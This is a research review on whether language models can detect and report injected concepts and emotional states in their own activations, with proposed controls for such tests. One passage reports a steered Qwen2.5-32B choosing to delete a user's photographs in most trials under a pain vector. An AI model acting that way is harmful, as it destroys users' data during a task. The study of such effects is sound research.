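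The author compared such shifts in 14 open models. On average, injection shifted answers to the question about injected thoughts no more than answers to the factual questions. But individual models differed widely in both directions, so the average doesn't show that injection affects the two kinds of question equally in any one model. Injection mostly made the models less certain. It moved a confident "no" towards "yes", and in several models it moved a confident "yes" to questions like "Is the Earth round?" towards "no".

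Lederman and Mahowald (2026) provide evidence against this explanation in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. Even when the models denied an injection, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on control trials. Injection lowered this ratio on simple factual questions. The log-odds objection doesn't apply, because log-odds are the logarithm of this ratio. However, a ratio in the middle layers may not reflect what determines the final answer.

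They also tried questions much closer to the original, such as whether somebody had injected a thought into a different model. At many layers, the steered models said "yes" to this as often as to the original question. The researchers attribute those results to a bias towards "yes" and focus on the other layers in their later experiments. Even at those layers, one setting made Qwen say in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and agree in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Reports of injected thoughts were more common than either of these.

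Steering makes some false "yes" answers more likely, especially on odd questions, but this doesn't seem to account for all the detections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found much the same with factual questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Injection raised the probability of "yes" on these by up to 25.8 points, compared with up to 39.1 for the question about injected thoughts. With some prompts, the probability rose more on the factual questions. So even when a model gives no false positives without steering, its detection rate means little until we compare it with how often the model answers "yes" to a similar question under the same steering.

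### Detecting something and guessing what it is

Even if a model does detect an injection, it may not identify which concept was injected. Under what Lederman and Mahowald call the content-agnostic hypothesis, the model detects that something is unusual, then either makes a default guess or names the right concept because steering makes that word more likely.

Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and "apple" made up 74.8% of those wrong guesses. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lindsey saw something similar in a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. On control trials, where no concept was injected, it sometimes reported injected thoughts, most often "apple" and "elephant".

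(The grader may have made the wrong guesses look less related to the injected concepts than they were. Lederman and Mahowald had told it to be extremely lenient, so it may have marked near misses as correct.)

Their other experiments try to change identification without changing detection:

- **Giving a hint.** They replaced the model's "Ok" with the concept itself, such as "Bread". This raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the hint produced no false positives.
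- **Stopping early.** They removed the vector before Qwen began its answer. Detection barely changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often if they had injected it at layer 50 or later.
- **Timing the answer.** Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20, and after about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

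These results fit the hypothesis, though stopping the injection early made no significant difference at layers 20 to 40. At those layers, Qwen can apparently name some concepts after the injection has stopped.

*Introspection or entropy?* includes a simpler test of whether a model's "yes" depends on which concept is injected. The author asked models whether they detected a thought about oceans while injecting either "oceans" or a very different concept, such as "masquerades". Whether the injected concept matched the question made no statistically significant difference in any of the 14 models.

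The nine-concept test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B seems to contradict the hypothesis, since the model could often choose the right number after the researchers had removed the vector. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognises them as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Rivera and Africa's fine-tuned Gemma still named the injected concept 89% of the time when the prompt suggested the wrong one. The hypothesis therefore seems to apply to models without such training, and it may not hold for all of those. Lindsey's 20% doesn't settle whether it holds for Claude, because that figure counts only trials in which the model both detected and named the concept.

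### When the prompt alone pushes the concept

A model may also be detecting that its state is unusual, rather than detecting an injection specifically. In Lindsey's experiment, every trial with altered activations also puts the model in an unusual state, so a "yes" could reflect either. Singh and colleagues separate the two with a third condition, called "gaslight", in which they leave the activations unaltered but start the prompt with a passage telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must relate everything to it.

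Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B all still reported injected thoughts when given only the passage. Gemma did so on 48.5% of these trials, compared with 10.9% of injection trials and none of the ordinary control trials. The test isn't completely fair, because the models had to choose between "injection" and "no injection", and neither describes an attempt to manipulate them through the prompt.

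Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with "prompt manipulation" as a third option. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B gave each answer in one version.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the passage | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

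After an injection, Llama named the prompt as the cause about as often as it named the injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. A different wording also gave poor results, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered "nothing".

I think this result is weaker than it appears, for two reasons. First, a careful reader could identify the manipulative passage without any introspection, yet Llama answered "nothing" on 55% of those trials, so its mistakes may partly reflect trouble with the task. Second, the researchers reported the layer at which each model detected injections most accurately, which for Llama was layer 2 of 80. A change that early is close to a change in the input words, so it should be unusually hard to tell from a manipulated prompt. Lindsey's best results came from injections about two thirds of the way through the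 model. Even so, Llama chose "injection" more than twice as often for real injections as for the passage.

Claude models can keep an injected concept separate from the text they read, in at least one sense. Lindsey injected the vector for an unrelated word while a model read a sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models he tested did both tasks well above chance, but neither task required them to identify where the word came from.

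Models are also more sensitive to some disturbances than others. Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors only when Lindsey made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported them in only 9 of 100 trials. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, random noise of the same length as the concept vector barely changed the probability of "yes". So a model doesn't detect every irregularity, though this may be only because random vectors affect its later layers less.

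Singh and colleagues point out that even success in their three-way test wouldn't establish introspection, though they don't claim that models lack it. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually long might detect injections reliably without representing anything about the model's own state. Distinguishing such a rule from something more like introspection requires looking at how the model produces its answer.

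### How Gemma comes to say "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied this in Gemma-3-27B using 500 concepts (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). Their findings count against the simplest sceptical explanations.

The ability to tell injection trials from control trials depends on how developers train a model after it has learned to predict text. The base version of Gemma, which hasn't had this later training, reported an injected thought in 42.3% of control trials and about as often in injection trials. The finished version had no false positives and detected about 39% of injections at the best setting.

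To find which training stage was responsible, the researchers tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a copy after each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, it still couldn't tell injection trials from control trials. It first managed this after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers then ran their own training, starting from the copy made after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows the rate of "yes" answers on injection trials minus the rate on control trials.

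| Further training | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The contrast between better and worse answers evidently matters, but the subject of the training data doesn't seem to, since preference data from any single domain produced the ability to some extent. The researchers don't know why this kind of training works. One hint is that Gemma's base model says "yes" about as often as the finished model does when a concept is injected, so the later training seems mainly to have taught Gemma to say "no" when nothing has been injected.

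The researchers also tested whether some concepts are detected only because their vectors point along a direction that promotes "yes". They found that one direction matters a lot but doesn't fully explain detection. If it did, the vectors A − B and B − A couldn't both trigger detection for any two concepts A and B, since they point in opposite directions. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, both did so 23.3% of the time. In another test, the researchers obtained a single direction by subtracting the average vector of the undetected concepts from that of the detected ones, then split each concept's vector into its component along this direction and the remainder. For the detected concepts, swapping in the component from an undetected concept reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, while swapping the remainder instead reduced it to 44.4%.

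They then traced a two-stage mechanism. Late in the model, "gate" features promote the answer "No". These features are most active without an injected vector and become less active as an injected vector gets stronger, often regardless of its direction. In earlier layers, very many "evidence carrier" features each respond to particular kinds of injected vector and suppress the gates. When the suppression is strong enough, the model can say "yes".

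To test whether the gates matter, the researchers reset them during injection trials to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the suppressed values into runs without an injection made Gemma report an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When the researchers began Gemma's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, resetting the gates reduced correct naming from 57.7% to 46.2%. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and identification are largely separate.

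Like Qwen, whose signal fades in its last layers, Gemma seems able to detect more than it normally reports. Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, but also raised false positives from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the model raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false positives.

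Macar and colleagues conclude that their results are hard to reconcile with a general bias towards "yes". That seems right if the bias is a simple push along one direction. It is less clear that the results conflict with the explanation in *Introspection or entropy?*, that injection weakens confident answers. Many of the gates are active around negative answers to questions in general, so suppressing them might also weaken other confident denials. Measuring the same gates while a steered model answers questions about hands, cows and the shape of the Earth would test this.

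The mechanism is also compatible with Singh and colleagues' explanation. The evidence carriers might respond specifically to injected vectors, or to anything that makes the model's state unusual for its context. Recording the gates while a prompt tells Gemma that it is obsessed with bread would help distinguish these possibilities. If the prompt suppressed the gates as much as an injection does, a "yes" from Gemma would indicate only that its state was unusual.

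Most of this evidence comes from one model and an artificial situation. An injected vector usually has nothing to do with the text, and the model may notice it only because of that mismatch. When a model reads a gloomy review, its activations should also represent gloom, but that gloom fits the text, so a mechanism that detects mismatches might not detect it.

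## Can a model report its own emotional tone?

Several groups have tested whether models can report the positive or negative tone that text or steering produces in their own activations. They studied what this tone does in the model, not whether the model feels anything.

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards gloom. This may change what the model chooses. It may also make everything the model writes gloomy, whether the model is describing itself, a stranger or a kitchen table. The model may also recognise that its own state is gloomy. As with the vector for "love" in the previous section, correctly reporting gloom doesn't by itself show recognition, because a model that describes everything gloomily could give the same report.

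### Predicting labels made from activations

In neurofeedback, people see a score computed from their own brain activity and learn to change it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to test language models on ordinary text. The test used short first-person descriptions of moral and immoral acts, though the method would work the same way with film reviews.

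The researchers run each sentence through the model and average its activations at one layer. They measure how far this average extends along a chosen direction and label the sentence 1 or 0 depending on the result. They then show the model many labelled sentences in a prompt, without saying what the labels mean, and ask it to label a new one.

Some of the directions came from linear probes trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. Others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, which often have no obvious meaning. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels better when it was given more examples. It did best on the probe's direction, and it did better on components that captured more of the variation. Li and colleagues concluded that models can monitor a small part of their own activations.

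However, the model may only have noticed that kind acts get a 1 and cruel acts get a 0. It could then label the new sentence by reading it. It could do the same with reviews by working out that the labels follow sentiment.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they shuffled the moral labels at random before training the probe. The probe then defines an arbitrary direction, but the new labels still come from the model's activations, so a model that could inspect those activations could in principle predict the labels. The model's accuracy fell to near the majority baseline, the score for always giving the more common label. Second, they used linear probes to predict the principal-component labels from only the words' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them. These probes did at least as well as the model.

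The shuffled test may be too demanding, because an arbitrary direction may capture very little of what varies between sentences. A model could fail it and still have access to more meaningful directions. But the second test shows that the original task didn't require such access. Singh and colleagues also point out that ordinary sentiment classification depends on a model's activations, and nobody counts it as introspection, since a label such as "negative" describes the review being classified.

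### Reporting the strength of a belief

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied a state that is harder to guess from the text. They asked a model factual questions along with a false claim, such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York." They used Patchscopes to turn the model's activations into text as it reasoned about its answer. They defined the dominance of a belief, such as "New York", as the share of these activations that produced text mentioning it.

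They sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high, showed each model 30 labelled examples, and asked it to predict the labels of other questions. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B got 42% to 54% right, compared with 33% for guessing. But Singh and colleagues got 48% to 57% with linear probes that received only the starting vectors of two names, such as "France" and "New York". They suspect the probes pick up simple properties of the names, such as how common they are.

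Two further results are harder to explain from the names alone. When the two models' beliefs differed, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. When the researchers injected an activation that encoded the false answer, without changing the text, Gemma predicted "high" for that answer 47% of the time, up from 17%. Injecting an unrelated belief had little effect.

Singh and colleagues reply that the model may compute its prediction from the names, and that the injection disturbs this computation. An injected "New York" may act like a more prominent mention of New York. If so, the injected state affects the report without the model representing that state as its own belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that their results don't establish a separate monitoring mechanism.

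### Changing sentiment without changing the words

Li and colleagues also asked models to change their activations on purpose. Models did this most easily when they could write their own sentence, since writing about a kind act produces the activations associated with kind acts. The effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that even then, the model may have been preparing to write a kind sentence of its own.

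Their stricter test, from September 2026, hides the goal. The model has to repeat the same neutral sentence from a film review 50 times. After each repetition, it receives a score from 0 to 100, which a sentiment probe computes from its activations, and it has to make this score as high as possible. In one condition the score rewards positive activations, in another negative ones, and in a third it is random. Anyone who reads the conversation sees only the repeated sentence and the scores.

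Aoki and colleagues ran this test on four models and five layers, using sentences about morality and factual truth as well as review sentences. They made 120 comparisons between the two rewarded conditions and found a significant difference in the expected direction in 45, including 24 of the 40 that used review sentences. Every effect was small, less than half a standard deviation of the probe's output. At the middle layer, the review sentences' activations became more positive over the session in all three conditions, even when the score rewarded negativity.

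Some of the remaining difference could come from the scores themselves. As the activations drift towards positive, a model rewarded for positivity gets higher scores, while one rewarded for negativity gets lower scores. Reading high or low scores might shift sentiment without any deliberate control.

The test also provides little evidence about self-report. After each turn, the researchers asked whether the sentence was positive or negative, not what state the model was in.

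### Ratings from 0 to 9

A more direct method is to ask the model how happy it is. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) did this during ordinary conversations and compared the answers with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity.

To build the wellbeing probe, Martorell had Llama-3.2-3B answer neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works, once under a system prompt that made it happy and once under one that made it sad. The probe's direction is the difference between the two sets' average activations. On separate texts, the average scores of happy and sad examples were 3.34 standard deviations apart. The other three probes separated their texts by 1.67 to 3.60 standard deviations. The wellbeing probe's result shows that it detects happy or sad writing, but not that its direction captures the model's mood in a conversation about meal planning.

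Another model then played the user in 40 conversations of ten turns each. At every turn, Martorell copied the conversation, added a request to rate a state from 0 to 9, and never put the rating back into the original conversation. The model wrote nearly the same number every time, so Martorell used the average of the ten digits weighted by their probabilities:

E[rating] = Σ i · P(i)

For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.7 to "7" and 0.3 to "8", it will usually write 7, but its expected rating is 7.3. If the probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4, it will probably still write 7, but its expected rating rises to 7.4.

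These ratings tracked the probe's score for the reply the model wrote just before the rating question. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.68 for wellbeing and between 0.40 and 0.76 across the four states. For wellbeing it was already 0.52 after the first turn, so a shared drift over the conversation can't explain the correlation. However, wellbeing ratings rose over the conversations while the probe's wellbeing scores stayed flat.

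Steering moved the ratings as expected for all four states. Across the full range of strengths, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus shifted by 1.5 to 3.2 points. This shows that the steering vector influences the answer, but a vector that makes happy language more likely could also make a high happiness rating more likely. Testing whether the model recognizes its own state would also require asking the steered model to rate someone else's happiness. The correlation without steering has a similar problem, because a cheerful conversation may both raise the probe's score and suggest a high rating to any reader.

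The revised version, *Don't Ask*, uses eight models and 100 conversations, 40 of them on topics, such as another rejected job application, meant to bring out a particular state. It adds questions about how happy the user and the assistant each seem, which help separate a rating of the model from a rating of the conversation. It also asks the model to rate the length and formality of its last reply, which helps show how any rating question affects the probe's score.

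The new version also changes the probes by dividing each entry of the difference between averages by how much that entry normally varies. Without this correction, a single entry with very large values could dominate the probe's direction. When this happened in Gemma models, happy and sad texts became hard to separate or even swapped sides.

Martorell now reads the probe at several points, including the token where the model begins to answer the rating question. There, the probe's average correlation with the rating was 0.44 for wellbeing and 0.39 for interest, but only 0.12 for focus and 0.10 for impulsivity. These correlations are low for the point where the model produces its rating, though they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the models, conversations, probes and measurement points all differ.

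The main conclusion also changed. The first version presented numeric ratings as a practical complement to probes. According to Ferrara's summary in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), the later finding is that asking a model to rate its state displaces that state. A rating may then partly describe a state that the question created, even if it agrees with a probe applied to the answer. Anyone studying the tone of a conversation should therefore measure it before asking the model for a rating.

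### Choosing between two meaningless zones

A state can also affect what a model does even if the model never reports it. Berg and Kaiser (2026) studied this in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, where valence means how good or bad a state is. They looked at models' choices because a model may have learned its answers about feelings in training.

They started with short first-person passages by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 56 for each of four positive states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity) and four negative ones (distress, frustration, weariness and dread). They took the difference between the average activations on the positive and negative passages as a steering vector, then removed its components along the ten directions in which activations on a set of neutral passages varied most.

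In each session, the model "visits" two places with arbitrary names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and writes a few sentences about every visit. The researchers steer it during the visits to one zone only. They then switch the steering off and ask in which zone it would like to continue. They measure the preference as

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

If the model gives the steered zone a probability of 0.6 and the other zone 0.4, then m = log 1.5, or about 0.41. If it gives both zones the same probability, m is 0.

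Positive steering makes the model write more favourably about a zone, so it could choose by rereading its own words. In a second design, the model therefore writes all the passages without steering. The researchers then run the finished text through the model again and add the steering vector only at the tokens about one zone. This leaves the text unchanged but alters the KV cache, which stores the vectors that attention uses to look back at earlier tokens.

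The altered cache was enough to change which zone the model chose in five of seven open models. Positive steering made the steered zone more attractive, and negative steering made it less attractive. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects. The effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, so the vector wasn't just making one zone's name more likely. Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B didn't show a robust effect.

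This is good evidence that a hidden state affects behaviour, but the models didn't treat the state as particularly their own. Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones, and steered the model while it processed her visits. In the three models they tested, this shifted the model's own choice of zone by 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering it during its own visits did. The steering also changed which zone the models expected Sam to choose, although Sam had visited neither. It seems to have made the zone itself look good or bad, rather than leaving a record of the model's state during its visit.

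In a final experiment, OLMo-2-32B could call a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment", which was the steering. It did so in about 35% of rounds under full negative steering and 21% at half strength, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% with random vectors. In one conversation it wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences, and cleared the negative steering in the same turn. But unlike the experiment with the zones, this one did not keep the text the same, so the model could read its own gloomy output and may have been correcting its writing.

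### Asking about injected pain, sadness and fear

Ferrara tested reports and behaviour under the same kind of steering. The vectors for pain, sadness and fear came from Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, who had compared descriptions of pain with descriptions of other unpleasant states. Ferrara used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, and also tested both Qwen models with extra weights that reduce their trained tendency to deny feelings, making five set-ups in all.

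Ferrara adds one of the vectors while the model performs a neutral task. In a new turn, the model has to say whether anything changed and choose between pain, sadness, fear, a push without emotion, and nothing. In the main experiment, the model's processing of the task and its answer still includes the vector, but its processing of the question that follows does not. In a text-only run, the model reads the same transcript with no vector added.

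The vector added almost nothing to the reports. In the three set-ups with the smaller models, there were 108 combinations of emotion, wording and strength, each with 120 trials. The model named the right emotion with the vector but missed it from the text alone in only two of these trials, each from a different combination. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 steered trials, half of them with the weights that reduce denial.

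Those extra weights changed the answers but didn't make them more accurate. With one wording, the smaller Qwen model reported a pattern without emotional character in at least 90% of trials, including those with no vector. So a habit of denying feelings doesn't seem to be the only obstacle to an accurate report.

The word "pain" may explain some of the mistakes. When Ferrara steered Llama along the pain direction and had it continue the words "I feel:", it wrote about being guilty, ashamed or worthless, and never about physical pain. A model that accurately described such a state might choose "sadness", which would count as a mistake. The choice of word can't explain why the models usually said that nothing had changed.

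### Separating a coloured report from a recognised state

Models might report a state more easily while they are still in it. Ferrara therefore repeated the test with the vector active during the question and the answer, at 0.6 and 1.5 times the length of a typical activation. At the lower strength, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports.

At the higher strength, they often stopped answering in the required format and wrote things like "I'm a fake, I'm a fraud". Another model, which didn't know which vector had been active, sorted these replies into categories. Such a reply could reflect recognition, or the vector could be colouring everything the model writes. Ferrara used two comparisons to help tell these apart:

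- **The steered model judges someone else's passage.** The model gets a neutral passage, such as one about a kitchen table, with the vector still active, and has to name its emotional tone. If it finds pain there as often as in itself, the steering is probably colouring both answers.
- **An unsteered model judges the steered answer.** This reader gets the steered model's answer to the original task as if someone else had written it. Its judgement shows how much of the emotion anyone could find in the words.

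The table shows how often the steered model named the injected emotion at the higher strength, without the extra weights.

| Injected emotion | Model | In itself | In the neutral passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.8% | 38.3% |
| Pain | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Pain | Qwen2.5-32B | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Fear | Qwen2.5-7B | 37.2% | 7.5% |
| Fear | Qwen2.5-32B | 15.8% | 0% |
| Sadness | Qwen2.5-32B | 43.9% | 28.3% |

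Llama's 37.8% is not even a modest success, because the model also identified pain in 38.3% of neutral passages. The fear result for Qwen2.5-7B is more interesting, because the model named fear in itself about five times as often as in the passage.

Even so, this doesn't establish that Qwen recognised its fear. "How do you feel right now?" invites a first-person reply, and a fear vector can easily make that reply sound frightened. A passage about a table gives the model something else to describe. A closer control would keep the vector active and ask how the user feels, with no information about the user in the text. The pattern was also inconsistent. Of the 20 combinations of set-up, strength and emotion (fear or sadness), the model named the emotion more often in itself in six and less often in two.

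The unsteered readers found much more emotion than the models reported. They judged pain-steered answers to express pain in 15% to 79% of trials, depending on the set-up. When the models received the same kind of transcript with no vector and answered about themselves, they named pain in only 5 of 1,800 reports. This rate can't be compared directly with the 37.2% for fear, where the vector was active throughout. The text-only self-report is therefore a weak baseline. It scores low because the question is about the model's own state, even though another reader can detect the emotion in the text.

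### A state that changes choices but not reports

The pain vector had large effects on behaviour. Ferrara offered Qwen2.5-32B two buttons, one that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp. The model chose to delete the photographs in 80.2% of trials under the pain vector and in 29.2% under the sadness vector.

In a related task, the model was told that the harmful button would relieve its pain, while the other button did nothing. The pain vector again led to many harmful choices, but the model didn't name pain in any of 1,212 reports, including 373 that followed such a choice. The effect on behaviour depended heavily on the order of the buttons. With the pain vector, the model deleted photographs in 92.1% of trials when the harmful button came first and 15.8% when it came second. Without the vector, it never deleted them. The vector's effect apparently comes partly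 from pushing the model towards the first option.

The activations contained the information that the models failed to report. At the last token before the report, a linear probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 58% to 77% when given only the altered text. Ferrara then trained extra weights for four of the set-ups to report the injected state. The transcripts were identical across conditions, so the models couldn't infer the state from the text. On new tasks, the trained models named pain, sadness and fear correctly every time.

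This training didn't give the models a general ability to report emotions. Ferrara trained another version of Qwen2.5-7B on six vectors, including pain, fear and joy, and tested it on five others. With the wording used in training, it named the new ones at most 6% of the time. It reported sadness as pain in every trial and often reported anger as fear, apparently because pain and fear were the most similar vectors it had learned to name. Training had never rewarded the words "sadness" or "anger", which may be the only reason the model didn't use them.

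## How should a test of sentiment reading guard against false detections?

A verbaliser can describe a text's sentiment correctly without reading it from the activation, and no single control rules out every way this can happen. A test of whether a verbaliser's descriptions reveal the sentiment in a target model's activations needs ordinary reviews, because users would care about that kind of text. It also needs neutral texts with sentiment added to their activations, because the verbaliser can't infer that sentiment from the words.

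### The texts and the vectors

For natural activations, the researcher uses 400 film reviews, half positive and half negative. Neither the verbaliser nor the probe should have trained on these reviews, and ideally the verbaliser shouldn't have trained on any sentiment questions. Text inversion is still possible, so the descriptions have to identify sentiment more accurately than both chance and a text-only reader.

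For steered activations, the researcher uses 300 neutral passages, such as bus timetables and instructions for assembling a table. The researcher runs the target model on each passage several times, changing only the vector added at one layer.

One run adds a positive sentiment vector and another adds the same vector with its sign reversed, so the two vectors have the same length. Berg and Kaiser built their vectors this way. For each model, they chose the greatest vector strength that detectably changed the tone of its writing and kept the writing coherent.

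A third run goes through the same code but adds nothing, to check that the code itself has no effect. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) reports a similar check, in which putting a model's own activations back into it left its score exactly the same.

A fourth run adds a random vector of the same length as the sentiment vector, to test whether the verbaliser reports a tone whenever something unusual is present. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) used this control on models that take images as well as text. Gemma-3-27B reported an injected thought in 44.7% of trials with a concept vector and in none of 150 trials with a random one. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), three models had to identify which of ten tokens the researchers had altered,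 and they did worse than chance when the researchers used random vectors.

However, a random vector usually disturbs a model less than a meaningful vector of the same length, as Khan and colleagues found with the sentiment direction. The fifth run therefore uses an impact-matched vector, which is a random vector lengthened until it changes the target's next-word probabilities as much as the sentiment vector does. The researcher can measure this change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

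Some of the impact-matched vectors should represent real concepts unrelated to sentiment, in case the verbaliser describes any concept as something pleasant. Lederman and Mahowald found that when Qwen's self-reports named the wrong concept, the guesses were more positive in tone than the injected concepts, even with "apple" excluded. A verbaliser with this kind of bias would do well on positive steering without detecting its direction, so the researcher should score positive and negative steering separately.

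The table lists what each condition excludes.

| Condition | False explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of positive and negative reviews | The verbaliser favours one answer, and most of the reviews happen to fit it |
| Text-only reader | The words alone are enough to answer |
| Verbaliser with no activation | The answer comes from the question or from habit |
| Shuffled activations | Any real activation would produce the same descriptions |
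| Neutral passages with nothing added | The verbaliser finds a tone in everything |
| Positive against negative steering | The verbaliser notices a disturbance and guesses its tone |
| Random vector of equal length | Any added vector of that length produces the answer |
| Impact-matched vector | The answer depends on how much the vector disturbs the model |
| Probe on held-out texts | The verbaliser failed because the activations lacked the information |

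To shuffle the activations, the researcher gives the verbaliser an activation from one text and scores its answer against the label of another. If the score barely changes, the description doesn't depend on which text the activation came from. The run with no activation can't show this, because a verbaliser may answer differently just because it has received an activation, regardless of which one.

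Strong sentiment in the text may also hide the added vector. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma a picture of an unrelated object instead of a plain grey image, it reported only 15.3% of injected concepts. Results on neutral text such as bus timetables may therefore be too optimistic, so the researcher should also steer some reviews against their tone, for example by adding a negative vector to a positive review.

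If the researcher questions the target model itself instead of using a verbaliser, the test needs different controls. One is to tell the model in the prompt that it is gloomy, without steering it. Another is to ask the steered model an unrelated question, which can reveal a general shift towards "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that such a shift entirely explained its models' apparent detections. A third is to ask the steered model for the first word that comes to mind. Gemma named the injected concept 3.3% of the time when asked this and 31.3% when asked about injected thoughts, so steering towards the word doesn't explain most of its success.

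### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose the researcher collects 100 descriptions in each condition and gets the results below. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What the researcher added | "Positive" | "Negative" | No clear tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive vector | 20 | 1 | 79 |
| Negative vector | 2 | 18 | 80 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 98 |
| Random vector of equal length | 1 | 2 | 97 |
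| Impact-matched vector | 12 | 3 | 85 |

For positive steering, the hit rate H is 20% and the false-alarm rate F is 1%. A standard measure from psychology, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), combines the two:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Here d′ = −0.842 − (−2.326), or about 1.48. A verbaliser with a lower threshold for reporting a detection, with 50% hits and 7% false alarms, also has a d′ of about 1.48. One that calls everything positive has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is 0.

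Detection of positive steering looks much worse when compared with impact-matched vectors. The false-alarm rate is 12%, and d′ falls to 0.33, so most of the apparent success was a response to disturbance. For negative steering, the same comparison gives a d′ of 0.97. These invented results would therefore be better evidence that the verbaliser reads negative sentiment than that it reads positive sentiment. Averaging the results for positive and negative steering would hide this difference.

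Suppose instead that the verbaliser had called none of the 100 unsteered passages positive. Its true false-alarm rate could plausibly still be about 3%, because at that rate the chance of no false alarms in 100 trials is about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A 3% rate would reduce d′ from 1.48 to 1.04.

A test with no false alarms in n trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3/n. Lederman and Mahowald found no false alarms in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran 972 trials without an injection and got three false alarms, so Gemma's true rate with that prompt is probably below 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.5% takes about 600 trials with no false alarms.

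The false-alarm rate also depends on the wording of the prompt. With a paraphrased prompt, Gemma reported injected thoughts for 93% of the pictures of objects, although nobody had injected anything. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in 96.67% of unaltered trials when the ten tokens were labelled with letters, but in only 13.33% when they were labelled with shuffled digits. The controls must therefore use exactly the same questions and answer options as the steered trials.

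Unbalanced data can make a useless verbaliser look accurate. If 85 of 100 reviews are positive, a verbaliser that always outputs "positive" gets 85% right and appears to beat a probe that gets 84%. But its accuracy is 100% on positive reviews and 0% on negative ones, which averages 50%. Shuffling the activations would also expose the problem, because the score would stay at 85%.

### An attempt to combine the controls

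The most ambitious attempt to run such controls together is *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026). Ferrara tested whether eight open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, could tell when something had changed their computation. Ferrara took items from twelve existing benchmarks, altered activations while a model processed an item, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. In paired "sham" trials, Ferrara asked the same question but altered nothing. A separate copy of the model answered from the visible text alone.

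No model's reports distinguished the altered runs from the sham runs. In the largest set of trials, 11,216 pairs from two models, d′ was 0.0039 and the AUC was about 0.5007. Qwen2.5-7B reported no change in essentially every trial. Mistral-7B reported a change in 94.9% of altered runs and would have looked like an excellent detector without the sham runs, but it also reported a change in 89.5% of those.

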